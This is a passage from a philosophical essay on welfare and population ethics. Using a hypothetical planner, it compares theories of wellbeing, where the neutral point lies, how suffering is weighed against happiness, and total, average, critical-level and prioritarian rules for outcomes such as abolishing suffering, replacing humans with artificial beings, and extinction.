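Sen and Nussbaum focus on people's real opportunities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In Sen's example, someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. A planner who followed this approach would offer Ruth something for her grief and let her turn it down.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity and the ability to live a human life of normal length. The list also covers the ability to avoid pain that does no good and the ability to grieve, so the planner should treat Ruth's arthritis but must not take away her capacity for grief. Each capability has a threshold, and plenty of one does not make up for falling short in another. Ruth would fall below several thresholds in the machine, however blissful it was, because she could no longer be with anyone or do anything.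 Nussbaum offers the list as an account of what governments owe people, not as a complete theory of welfare, so she can allow that a good life involves more.

This approach gives the planner nothing to maximise, and no further instruction once Ruth is above every threshold. A planner who wanted a score would have to combine the capabilities into an index, as the United Nations does with life expectancy, schooling and income in its Human Development Index. But in an index, more of one thing can make up for less of another, which Nussbaum's thresholds are meant to prevent.

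The thresholds can also move. If medicine enabled most people to live to 150, a normal human life would be longer and dying at eighty would be premature. A capability theorist could then support one extension of life after another without setting out to abolish ageing.

### How much people say they want

To satisfy people's desires, a planner needs to know how much of each good thing they want. *How much is enough in a perfect world* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of 2,392 adults in nine countries and regions, and then of 5,650 adults in 27. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". They also said how long they would like to live, first with normal ageing and then with a pill that gave them eternal youth.

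Average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did so for happiness. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with the pill. Even with the pill, only 29.3 per cent wanted to live for ever.

People in places influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism had more moderate ideals. In the second study their ideals averaged 72, compared with 78 elsewhere, and their median ideal lifespan with the pill was 100 years, compared with 150. Hornsey and colleagues argue that reluctance to use the ends of a scale doesn't fully explain the difference, because people could write in any lifespan. But the answers about eternal youth changed considerably between the two studies. Peru's median rose from 150 years to 500, while China's fell from about 200 to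 120.

In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed surveys about ideal levels of life satisfaction and found even larger differences. In Germany, 86 per cent of people thought it ideal to be at least "very happy". In Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan, at least 70 per cent chose something lower. A government that tried to maximise life satisfaction in those countries would be aiming for a level most respondents did not consider ideal.

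These answers matter a lot to a planner who counts people's present desires. Giving people what they say they want would leave most of them with some sadness but little illness, and most would eventually die, even if they could stay young.

The answers are weaker evidence about welfare. People can be wrong about what is good for them, and someone who asks for 75 out of 100 has not shown that 80 would harm her. The wording probably matters too. Ruth is unlikely to choose a life with "no sadness ever" while thinking of her brother's funeral, but she might welcome a much better ordinary mood. Nobody asked about Pearce's gradients. A woman of forty who wants to live to 90 may also want another year when she is 89. Since 90 is not far above present life expectancy, many people may have learned to want roughly what they expect to get.

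### The four outcomes within one life

The table applies these theories to one person at a time. A theory favours an outcome that would raise that person's welfare, permits one that need not change it, and excludes one that would lower it. In the last two columns, she lives out her natural life, and her generation is then followed by artificial beings or by nobody. If she were killed instead, and the years ahead would have been good for her, her death could count as a loss under each theory. Happier successors would not make up for that loss, because their welfare is not hers.

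Desire theorists disagree about whether events after someone's death can affect how well her life went. The table is based on the view that they can. A theorist who ignores such events would permit replacement and extinction, provided that neither frustrated any of the person's other desires.

| What counts as good for her | Abolition | Simulated pleasure | Gradual replacement | Gradual extinction without replacement |
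|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Favours | Favours if it feels better than her real life | Permits if her last years are no less pleasant | Permits if her last years are no less pleasant |
| Getting what she wants now | Favours, except for suffering she wants to keep | Excludes unless she wants it | Excludes if she wants humanity to continue | Excludes if she wants anyone to come after her |
| Satisfying any desires, including new ones | Favours | Favours once she wants it | Permits once she no longer minds | Permits once she no longer minds |
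| Getting what she would want if informed | Depends on how we idealise her desires | Depends on how we idealise her desires | Depends on how we idealise her desires | Depends on how we idealise her desires |
| Satisfaction with her life | Favours if her rating rises | Favours, unless her rating must be informed | Permits if it does not trouble her | Permits if it does not trouble her |
| An objective list | Favours if pleasure is on the list and she loses nothing else on it | Excludes, unless pleasure can outweigh the rest | Permits, unless the list includes having human descendants | Permits, unless the list includes leaving something to later generations |
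| Perfecting her human capacities | Permits if her capacities stay intact | Excludes | Permits | Permits |
| Capabilities | Favours relief from useless pain, excludes removing the capacity for grief | Excludes | Permits if she remains free to have children | Permits if she remains free to have children |

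## How suffering is weighed against happiness, and where zero lies

Suppose a man rates his satisfaction with life at 3 out of 10 and has ten years left. Even if the planner accepts that rating as a guide to his welfare, she still has to decide whether those years are worth having. If the neutral level is 0, each year adds 3 points and the ten years count as 30. If it is 2, they count as 10. If it is 5, they count as −20, and a planner who cared only about the total would think it better for him to die now.

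The planner must also decide how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness. With neutral at 5 and suffering counting double, the ten years come to −40. Someone who denies that positive welfare exists, as Knutsson does, would in effect put neutral at the top of the scale. The ten years would then count as −70, and even a year at 10 would add nothing.

### Where people put the neutral level

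Dupret and Plant (2026) explain in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* that the two obvious choices for the neutral point on a 0–10 life satisfaction scale, 5 and 0, are both awkward. Someone at 5, the middle of the scale, is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. But many people around the world report less than 5, so setting the neutral point there would imply that extending their lives makes things worse. If the neutral point is 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0. A number in between avoids both results but has no theory behind it.

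The choice of neutral point matters to charities as well as to planners considering extinction. In Dupret and Plant's example, saving someone who will live thirty more years at a wellbeing level of 7 is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2. Lowering the neutral point from 5 to 2 could therefore make a charity that prevents deaths look two and a half times as good relative to one that treats depression, with no new evidence about either.

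Surveys asking people where zero welfare lies on a scale of life satisfaction have produced results from 0.56 to 6.05. Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. Asking 79 people in Britain at what level of satisfaction life stops being worth living gave 1.26, while asking 128 where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance gave 5.30. The lowest figure came from asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya when life becomes worse than dying, and the highest from asking what level would make an extra year minimally acceptable.

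Dupret and Plant put the average of these results at 2.82, and recommend that analysts show how their conclusions change with different neutral levels. The recommendation seems more useful than the average, since the studies asked different questions and their average may not answer any of them. Most of the samples are also very small. In the largest survey, still unpublished, 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain compared policies, and their answers put the neutral level at 2.39 when the alternative was dying and 2.54 when it was never existing. These levels are almost the same, whereas Benatar thinks a life must be far better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing.

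The right figure may depend on what counts as good for a person. A hedonist using a happiness scale has a reason to choose 5 if 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. Dupret and Plant suggest that, on a life-satisfaction theory, people might decide for themselves when their lives are worth continuing, so the answer could be 2 for one person and 4 for another. They also suggest that people who rate their satisfaction at 2 may expect their happiness to be about neutral, which would explain why surveys often put the neutral level well below the middle of the satisfaction scale. Researchers could check this by asking the same people about both happiness and satisfaction.

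### Equal weight, extra weight and thresholds

Many people would give suffering and happiness equal weight by default. The ethics website Socrethics criticises well-being researchers for typically doing so without defending it. Equal weight also has no definite meaning without a common unit. Suppose one planner thinks the worst agony is ten times as far from neutral as the greatest joy, and weighs them equally. Another thinks they are equally far from neutral, but gives suffering ten times the weight. Both would require ten hours of that joy to make up for each hour of agony, so their choices could never show which planner was right.

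If happy and unhappy people are equally far from neutral and suffering counts *k* times as much as happiness, a population's total welfare is zero when a share *k*/(1 + *k*) of its members are happy. That share is half when *k* is 1, three quarters when it is 3, and 99 per cent when it is 100. However large *k* is, enough happiness can compensate for any amount of suffering. Some people cannot believe this about torture and prefer a lexical threshold, a depth of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

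In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's joy depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and a few citizens walk away when they learn of it. The story seems to support a threshold, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, gives a different explanation of why readers sympathise with those who leave. He thinks we judge it wrong to use the child in this way, and we can judge this even if the city's happiness is great enough to compensate for her suffering. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and her suffering does nothing for the city, though rescuing her would destroy it. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his own reaction to a similar case stays the same after this change.

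### An argument for a threshold

Mogensen's own argument for a threshold starts from claims about whole lives that people might accept without having thought about thresholds. Here, a "lousy" life is one that falls just short of being worth living.

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
2. However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lousy lives alongside them makes the outcome worse.
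3. Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
4. If one population is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
5. Adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million lousy ones. Then, by claims 4 and 5, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million lousy ones. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten million billion lousy ones, which contradicts claim 1. The same contradiction follows if we replace a million with any other number. Given claim 3, a single tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of lousy lives.

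If a trillion blissful lives were added to the world, then by claim 2 some number of lousy lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than that many lousy lives, so it would also outweigh the trillion blissful lives. The same reasoning applies to any number of blissful lives, so no number of them can make up for one tortured life.

Mogensen does not say we should accept this conclusion, which seems to favour the extinction of all sentient life, because somebody in the future will almost certainly have a life that bad. A defender can reply that the threshold may be so low that nobody will ever fall below it, or that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how outcomes rank. A planner who must bring about the highest-ranked outcome cannot use the second reply.

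Rejecting any of the five claims also causes problems. Mogensen cannot take rejecting claim 4 seriously. Without claim 5, whether we should have children might depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which Parfit thought absurd. Claim 3 is easier to reject, since some populations may be impossible to rank. But the other claims still imply that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Mogensen cites an expected total of 10²⁸ future people. If the fixed number is ten billion, the planner would have to expect fewer than one in a billion billion of those future people to live in torment.

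Someone who rejects claim 1 will probably have to say that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and total utilitarians are committed to it. She could instead say that neither population is worse. But if she keeps claims 2, 4 and 5, she must then say that the immediate end of sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many people also flourished in it.

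Someone who rejects claim 2 has to believe that some lives are good enough to justify creating any number of lousy ones. One theory with this result gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial goods, and compares the trivial totals only when the deep totals tie. A world with one life at (1, 0) and a billion at (0, −1) totals (1, −1,000,000,000), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). Mogensen notes that whether claim 2 is true could matter for how we judge the world as it is. If it is true and the lives of chickens and young fish are only just bad, those lives could easily outweigh the best human lives because there are so many of them.

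The argument also depends on where zero lies. If neutral is 5 on a life-satisfaction scale, a lousy life might score 4.9, and the person living it may be keen to go on. Claim 1, that torture is worse than any number of such lives, is then easy to believe, but claim 2, that enough of them would spoil a world of excellent lives, is hard to believe. If neutral is instead the point at which people would rather be dead, claim 2 becomes more plausible and claim 1 less so. The argument works only if both claims are believable at the same neutral level.

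Another objection applies to every threshold. We can imagine a long series of pains from torture to mild discomfort, each only slightly milder than the one before. If there is a threshold, a tiny change somewhere in the series must make an enormous moral difference. The Center for Reducing Suffering, an advocacy group, replies that a tiny change already makes such a difference at neutral, because a slightly bad state is worse than any amount of a neutral one. That is true, but only because any amount of a neutral state adds up to zero. It gives us no reason to expect another jump between two bad states.

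### States worse than dead

Health economists have had to decide, for practical use, where zero lies and how much illness reduces the value of a year. One QALY (quality-adjusted life year) is a year in full health, and economists weight each year of illness on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The weights usually come from interviews in which members of the public say how many years of life they would give up for better health. Someone who thinks ten years with severe back pain are as good as six healthy ones gives that pain a weight of 0.6.

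People say they would rather die immediately than live in some health states, which gives those states a negative weight. In the 1990s, British researchers asked how many healthy years would have to follow such a state to make the whole period as good as dying immediately. If six healthy years make up for four bad ones, simple addition gives the bad state a weight of −1.5. But the researchers rescaled negative answers so that none could fall below −1, which turned this −1.5 into −0.6. The rescaled weight no longer matched the trade-off between good and bad years that the person had given.

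Studies differ widely in how many health states they rate as worse than death, or below zero. The British weights from the 1990s put about a third of the 243 states they covered below zero, while another British measure, the SF-6D, puts none there. *Valuing health-related quality of life*, which produced weights for England from 996 interviews, puts only 5.1 per cent of states below zero, with the worst at −0.285. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, never adopted those weights. It now uses a British set based on interviews with 1,200 adults, in which the lowest weight is back down to −0.567 (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*).

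Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, scored the same 7,169 people with both of the newer sets. About 1.2 per cent were in states worse than dead on the British weights and 0.7 per cent on the English ones. Both figures are probably too low for the whole population, since the survey left out people living in institutions.

People in these states often disagree with the public about how bad they are. For *People in states worse than dead according to the EQ-5D UK value set*, Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115 whose health counted as worse than death on the 1990s weights. About 45 per cent of them said they were happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15 per cent were very dissatisfied with their lives. Bernfort and colleagues think people in poor health cope better than others expect. The sickest people may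 not have returned the postal questionnaire, but the replies still show that a planner who relied on the public's weights would have misjudged many lives.

Even when the weights are positive, their size affects decisions about extending life. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research group OHE, explains that the new British weights are higher on average for mild and moderate illness, which favours treatments that extend life over treatments that improve it. If a year of moderate illness counts as 0.8 of a healthy year instead of 0.7, prolonging life with that illness is worth more, but curing the illness is worth less.

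The WELLBY scale has no point marked "dead", so officials have to choose one, the neutral level, when they convert QALYs into WELLBYs. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* bases the lower end of its range of money values for a WELLBY on the official value of a QALY. Suppose a healthy year is worth £60,000 and healthy people report a life satisfaction of 8. Each point is then worth £10,000 if the neutral level is 2, because the £60,000 is spread over six points, but £20,000 if the neutral level is 5, because it is spread over only three. The neutral level can therefore affect the money value of a point even for policies that neither save nor create lives.

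### The share of unpleasant time

In 2006, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger proposed the U-index, which measures the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state and so avoids adding up intensities. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate how strongly they felt various emotions in each. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest feeling was negative. One person's 4 can be another person's 6, as long as each of them uses the scale in the same way for good and bad feelings. However, the index ignores how unpleasant an episode was, so an hour of mild irritation counts for as much as an hour of torture.

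A share can also fall because the worst-off are gone. Suppose nine people spend 10 per cent of their time in an unpleasant state and a tenth person spends 90 per cent. The average is 18 per cent. If the tenth person dies, it drops to 10 per cent, although nobody feels any better. A planner told to minimise the index could lower it by neglecting the most miserable people, or by preventing the birth of anyone likely to join them. She could not reach zero by ending all life, because the share is undefined when nobody is alive. If she had to minimise total unpleasant hours instead, ending all life would bring the total to zero.

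### How people trade suffering against happiness

Measuring feelings cannot establish how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering, so some researchers have asked the public. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always feel as if they were falling in love, while the rest always feel as if someone were torturing them. On average, participants said about 76 per cent of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. Others considered a world in which each person alternates between the two feelings, and said people would have to be happy 75 per cent of the time.

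Caviola and colleagues point out that a ratio of three to one may not show that people give suffering three times the weight, because participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. They therefore ran another experiment, in which 356 people saw a symmetrical scale from −100 to +100, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The table compares the participants' average answers with what equal weighting would require if "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100.

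| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share participants wanted to be happy | Share needed with equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |

No single weighting of suffering against happiness fits these averages. Suffering would need about 160 times the weight of happiness to explain the third row, and less than a twentieth of the weight of happiness to explain the last. Participants noticed intensity but did not multiply it by the number of people, so the surveys show that they worry more about suffering, but not what weight a planner should give it when adding up welfare.

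The answers also depend on what people imagine themselves doing. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, 14 people considered giving one person a minute of intense pain so that others could have a minute of equally intense pleasure. All but one said no number of others would be enough. They may have been reluctant to hurt someone, whatever they thought of the outcome.

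### Daily life and biased reports

Experience sampling asks people how they feel at random moments, so it doesn't rely on memory. A 2015 study by Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet used a phone app to sample more than 11,000 people and found that they felt positive emotions about 2.5 times as often as negative ones. American surveys using the U-index have found that people spend roughly a fifth of their waking time in an unpleasant state. If all the rest counts as pleasant, people have about four pleasant hours for each unpleasant one.

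Assuming good and bad moments are equally intense, both balances are positive when happiness and suffering have equal weight. If suffering has three times the weight, the first balance becomes negative and the second stays positive. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering* applies the asymmetry that Caviola and colleagues found to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for humanity. The calculation is shaky because no single exchange rate between happiness and suffering fits the answers in the Caviola surveys, and it also requires deciding where neutral lies on the evaluation scale.

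Benatar and Metzinger would say that the reports are too cheerful. Experience sampling partly answers this objection, because people rate their current mood instead of recalling last month's. But they may still describe as "fine" a mood that an unbiased judge would call slightly bad. To turn a ratio of 2.5 to 1 into an even balance, about 30 per cent of the positive reports would have to describe moods that were actually negative. That much error is possible, but far more would be needed for the bad to outweigh the good in almost every life, as Metzinger's machine concludes.

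Researchers could test for some kinds of bias. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys* describes a pilot study of whether people use rating scales the same way. One method is to have everyone rate the same short descriptions of other people's lives, and another is to compare people's ratings with objective facts about those people. Either might reveal that some people give high scores more readily than others, but if everyone exaggerates equally, comparing people with one another will not show it.

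Another test would be to ask people, at random moments, whether they would skip the next hour if any work in it were done for them. If people who say they are happy would skip most of their day, that would support Benatar. Refusals would be harder to interpret, because Metzinger could attribute them to existence bias. Benatar also counts discomforts that we have stopped noticing, but a hedonist can answer that a discomfort nobody feels does not make anyone's life worse.

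All these methods miss people who cannot answer, such as babies and people with advanced dementia, and hardly anyone in the last days of a painful illness will respond to an app. A few missing people make little difference to an average, but a single one could matter more than all the answers to someone who believes in a lexical threshold, a level of suffering so severe that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.

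## Whose lives count and how they are added up

Once a planner has settled how good each life is, she still has to decide whose lives to count and how to combine their welfare. Suppose ten people are alive now, and she must choose one of five futures for them and whoever comes after them. She gives each life two scores from now on, the first for happiness and the second for suffering. A life's net welfare is its happiness minus its suffering, and zero is the neutral level.

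| Outcome | Ten existing people | New lives | Total happiness | Total suffering | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | (60, 40) | 10 humans at (60, 40) | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| Abolition | (60, 5) | 10 humans at (60, 5) | 1,200 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Gradual replacement | (60, 40) | 20 artificial beings at (100, 10) | 2,600 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Sudden replacement | Die painlessly, (0, 0) | 30 artificial beings at (100, 10) | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |
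| Extinction | Die painlessly, (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sudden replacement has ten more artificial beings than gradual replacement because the extra beings live on what the ten humans would have used. The numbers are invented, so the individual totals matter less than how the planner's choice changes when she changes her rule.

Someone who wants only to minimise suffering chooses extinction, or abolition if extinction is unavailable. A total utilitarian chooses sudden replacement.

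### The total and the repugnant conclusion

A total utilitarian in effect multiplies the number of people by their average welfare. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives what is probably the best argument for doing so. He compares three worlds:

- World A contains one million people at 100.
- World A+ contains the same million people at 101, and another 99 million at 1.
- World Z contains the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

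A+ seems better than A, because the original people are happier and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because everyone in Z has the same welfare and the average rises from 2 to 3. So Z is better than A, although everyone in Z has a life only just worth living. Huemer can make a similar argument whenever Z's total welfare is even slightly greater than A's, and he concludes that a greater total is always better as far as welfare is concerned.

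Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. Its general form is that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares the larger population to a vast heap of bottles, each containing one drop of milk. In the planner's case, 3,000 simple artificial minds with a net welfare of 1 each would total 3,000, so a total utilitarian would prefer them even to sudden replacement.

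Huemer's argument is hard to fault. Even someone who ignores the 99 million extra people should prefer A+ to A, since the original people gain a point each. Parfit's earlier version did not include this gain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets it out, that version needs only the claim that A+ is no worse than A, so a critic could reply that the two worlds cannot be compared. To deny that Z is better than A+, a critic would have to say that equality makes things worse. She could also deny that "better than" is transitive, but then she might pay to swap A for A+, A+ for Z and Z for A, and end up back at A with less money.

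Someone may still be more confident that Z is worse than A than she is of any step in the argument. Huemer accepts that this can be a reasonable response to a paradox, but he distrusts the intuition here. We may be asking which world we would prefer to live in, which ignores how many other people get to live. We are also bad at imagining large numbers. Parfit replies that we don't need to picture a billion drab lives to understand the claim that no number of them would be enough. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Huemer's first point.

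Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks the conclusion stops seeming repugnant once we fill in the details. He imagines ten billion contented blue whales, each with a lifetime total of 1,000 units of happiness. He compares them with a vast number of ordinary humans who spend a third of their lives asleep and a third anxious or grieving, and end up with a total of 1 unit each. He doubts that the whales' world is obviously better. Many people will agree, but perhaps because they value human friendship and music for more than the happiness these bring. Tännsjö says that anyone who does so can give these things extra weight and still add up the total.

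Parfit hoped to avoid the conclusion by holding that enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives that are much less good. He thought comparisons between very different lives are often imprecise, so there need not be a sharp line at which lives stop being excellent. But he accepted that no numbers on a single scale could represent this view, so a planner who adopted it would have to rank outcomes without a score.

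The dispute over the repugnant conclusion has lasted for decades, and some philosophers think it has received too much attention. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that a theory need not avoid the conclusion to be acceptable. Their reasons differed, and only some think the conclusion is true.

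A planner who rejects the repugnant conclusion can still replace all ten humans, because the artificial beings in sudden replacement are more numerous than the humans and also have much better lives.

### Three ways to adjust the total

A planner who dislikes sudden replacement can still add up lives but change how she values each one. She can multiply suffering by a weight, *k*, as before. She can subtract a critical level, *c*, for each new life, so that creating someone improves the outcome only if that person's welfare is above *c*. Or she can add goods that depend on human limits, such as courage, weighted by *w*. Suppose an ordinary human life contains 30 units of these goods, a human life after abolition contains 10, and an artificial life contains none.

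| Outcome | Suffering multiplied by *k* | Critical level *c* for new lives | Goods tied to limits, with weight *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1,200 − 800*k* | 400 − 10*c* | 400 + 600*w* |
| Abolition | 1,200 − 100*k* | 1,100 − 10*c* | 1,100 + 200*w* |
| Gradual replacement | 2,600 − 600*k* | 2,000 − 20*c* | 2,000 + 300*w* |
| Sudden replacement | 3,000 − 300*k* | 2,700 − 30*c* | 2,700 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

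Sudden replacement scores highest when *k* is below 9, abolition when it is between 9 and 12, and extinction when it is above 12. Sudden replacement and abolition tie at 300 when *k* is 9, and abolition and extinction tie at 0 when it is 12. The participants in Caviola's surveys who wanted three happy people for each unhappy one implied a weight of 3, far below 9. But if sudden replacement were unavailable, abolition would score higher than gradual replacement above 2.8, so a weight of 3 would be enough to favour abolition.

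Extinction scores highest when *k* is above 12 only because abolition leaves each person with 5 units of suffering. If abolition left none, it would score 1,200 whatever the value of *k*, and would score highest whenever *k* was 6 or more. But designers might be able to remove the 10 units of suffering from each artificial life too. Sudden replacement would then score 3,000 at every value of *k*. Giving suffering more weight therefore protects humans only if their successors would also suffer.

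A critical level, *c*, lets a planner deny that barely good lives make the world better, however many there are. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes theories that subtract this level from every person's welfare. Subtracting it only for new people gives the same ranking here, because the ten existing people appear in all five outcomes. Sudden replacement ranks first when *c* is below 70, gradual replacement from 70 to 90, abolition from 90 to 110, and extinction above 110.

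However, a new human under Keep has a net welfare of only 20. If *c* is 70, the lowest level that would stop the planner from choosing sudden replacement, she must count each such birth as a loss of 50. Ten births would be a loss of 500, whereas creating one being in misery at −100 would be a loss of only 170, so she would create the miserable being if she had to do one or the other. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Lowering *c* makes it less extreme, but then enough lives just above a low critical level can outweigh any number of excellent ones. Greaves says critical-level theorists have to choose between these problems.

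Some critical-level theorists say that lives between zero and *c* make the world neither better nor worse, which avoids treating an ordinary birth as a loss. But Parfit objects that it would then be no worse if these people had lives barely worth living than if they had lives that were nearly good. If *c* were 70, the planner would see no difference between a new child with a welfare level of 20 and one with a level of 55, so she would have no reason to extend abolition to the next generation.

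Counting goods that depend on human limits, such as courage, favours keeping humans only if those goods get a large weight, *w*. Sudden replacement wins until *w* reaches 2.33, gradual replacement wins from there to 5.33, and Keep wins only above 5.33. At that weight, these goods count for 160 in one human life, eight times its net welfare. If artificial lives also contained 30 units of these goods, as Shiller thinks designers could arrange, each kind of replacement would gain 900*w* and Keep only 600*w*. Sudden replacement would then win at any weight. A defender of human limits therefore needs to show both that these goods deserve a weight above 5.33 and that our successors could not have them.

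### Taking an average

Average utilitarians rank populations by welfare per person. They avoid the repugnant conclusion because adding people with a welfare level of 1 to a population at level 90 lowers the average. Their view may also appeal to anyone who thinks that having more people does not in itself make a world better.

Critics often say that average utilitarianism implies we should kill everyone whose welfare is below average. Suppose one person is at 90 and another at 20, so the average is 55. If the second person is killed and no longer counts, the average rises to 90. But Greaves defines a population as everyone who ever lives, so the dead person still counts, at 0, and the average falls to 45. An average utilitarian who uses this definition can therefore object to the killing, but would still prefer that this person had never been born.

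Counting the dead makes little difference to the planner's choice. Sudden replacement averages 67.5 over forty people, including the ten who die, just ahead of gradual replacement at 66.7. Abolition averages 55, Keep 20 and extinction 0. If she left out the ten who die, sudden replacement would average 90.

But if she counts everyone who ever lives, she should also count people who died long ago. Suppose 1,000 people lived before the ten, with an average welfare of 75. Gradual replacement then gives the higher average, because the ten extra artificial beings in sudden replacement are each only about 15 above the average, or about 150 in total, which is less than the 200 that the existing humans lose. If those 1,000 people had averaged 20, sudden replacement would again give the higher average. It is hard to believe that whether to kill ten people today could depend on how happy their ancestors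 were.

Average utilitarians also face the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding ten ordinary humans at 20 to thirty artificial beings at 90 lowers the average to 72.5, while adding one miserable being at −10 lowers it only to 86.8, so average utilitarians would prefer to add the miserable being. Parfit's case of Hell Three, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes, is even worse for them. Everyone's life in it is hellish, yet average utilitarianism counts adding people whose lives are slightly less hellish as an improvement.

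Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise between total and average welfare. They multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population size but never passes a fixed ceiling, so adding lives at welfare level 1 cannot raise the score indefinitely. The planner would still choose sudden replacement, because it has the highest average and the most people. Parfit objects that suffering does not matter less when more people suffer. If it did, torturing a billionth person would be less bad than torturing the first.

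Theodore Sider showed that a rule can avoid the repugnant conclusion and still count every extra good life as an improvement. Among people with good lives, his rule gives most weight to the best off, slightly less to the next, and so on. But a planner who used this rule would object to taking 40 units of welfare from someone at 100 and giving them to someone at 20. Sider presented the rule only to show that one was possible, and did not recommend it.

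### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians can give extra weight to the worse off by taking the square root of each life's net welfare before adding the results. Raising someone from 0 to 20 then adds about 4.5 to the total, while raising someone from 70 to 90 adds about 1.1.

Sudden replacement still scores highest here, at 285, followed by gradual replacement at 234, abolition at 148, Keep at 89 and extinction at 0. The humans might seem to benefit because they are worse off than the artificial beings, but each human who lives out an ordinary life adds only 4.5, whereas an artificial being who lives on the same resources adds 9.5.

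Giving more priority to the worse off would not change the planner's choice, as long as a life at zero counts for nothing and more welfare always counts for more. Thirty lives at 90 would still count for more than twenty at 55, or than twenty at 90 and ten at 20. If she cared only about the worst-off person, she would choose abolition, because it leaves nobody below 55, while every other outcome leaves someone at 20 or 0. But she would then have to sacrifice any amount of other people's welfare for the smallest gain to the worst off.

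Tännsjö points out that prioritarians also face the repugnant conclusion, because they too add up a total, although a weighted one. The square root makes the conclusion easier to reach, since this prioritarian would need only 285 minds at 1 to outweigh thirty at 90, while a total utilitarian would need 2,701. Prioritarians do better in cases of suffering, because they need more cases of mild suffering than a total utilitarian does to outweigh a few cases of agony.

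### Counting only people who already exist

The ten existing people have a combined net welfare of 200 under Keep and gradual replacement, 550 under abolition, and 0 under sudden replacement and extinction. If the planner counts only them, she chooses abolition, even if she could instead replace them with a billion ecstatic beings.

This rule is one way of developing the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Greaves quotes Jan Narveson's summary of the attitude behind it: "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

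The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that someone does lose if we never create happy beings. He holds that people who never exist are merely possible beings, and that it is worse for them not to exist than to have good lives. Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reply that we can compare two things only if both have the feature we are comparing. Something with no temperature isn't at zero degrees, because zero degrees is a temperature. Similarly, they say, someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not a level of zero.

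Bykvist and Campbell's reply weakens the claim that being created is a benefit, but it does not show that new lives are unimportant. They think we can explain our duties to future people without giving moral status to those who never exist. A total utilitarian can say that a happy life makes the world better even if the person who lives it is not better off than if she had never existed.

It is also hard to be consistently neutral about new lives. Suppose the planner thinks that creating a certain child with a welfare level of 20 would be exactly as good as not creating her. A neutral planner must think the same about creating that child with a level of 55. Then creating the child at 20 would be as good as creating her at 55, which is plainly false. John Broome used a similar argument against the idea that adding a person always leaves the world equally good.

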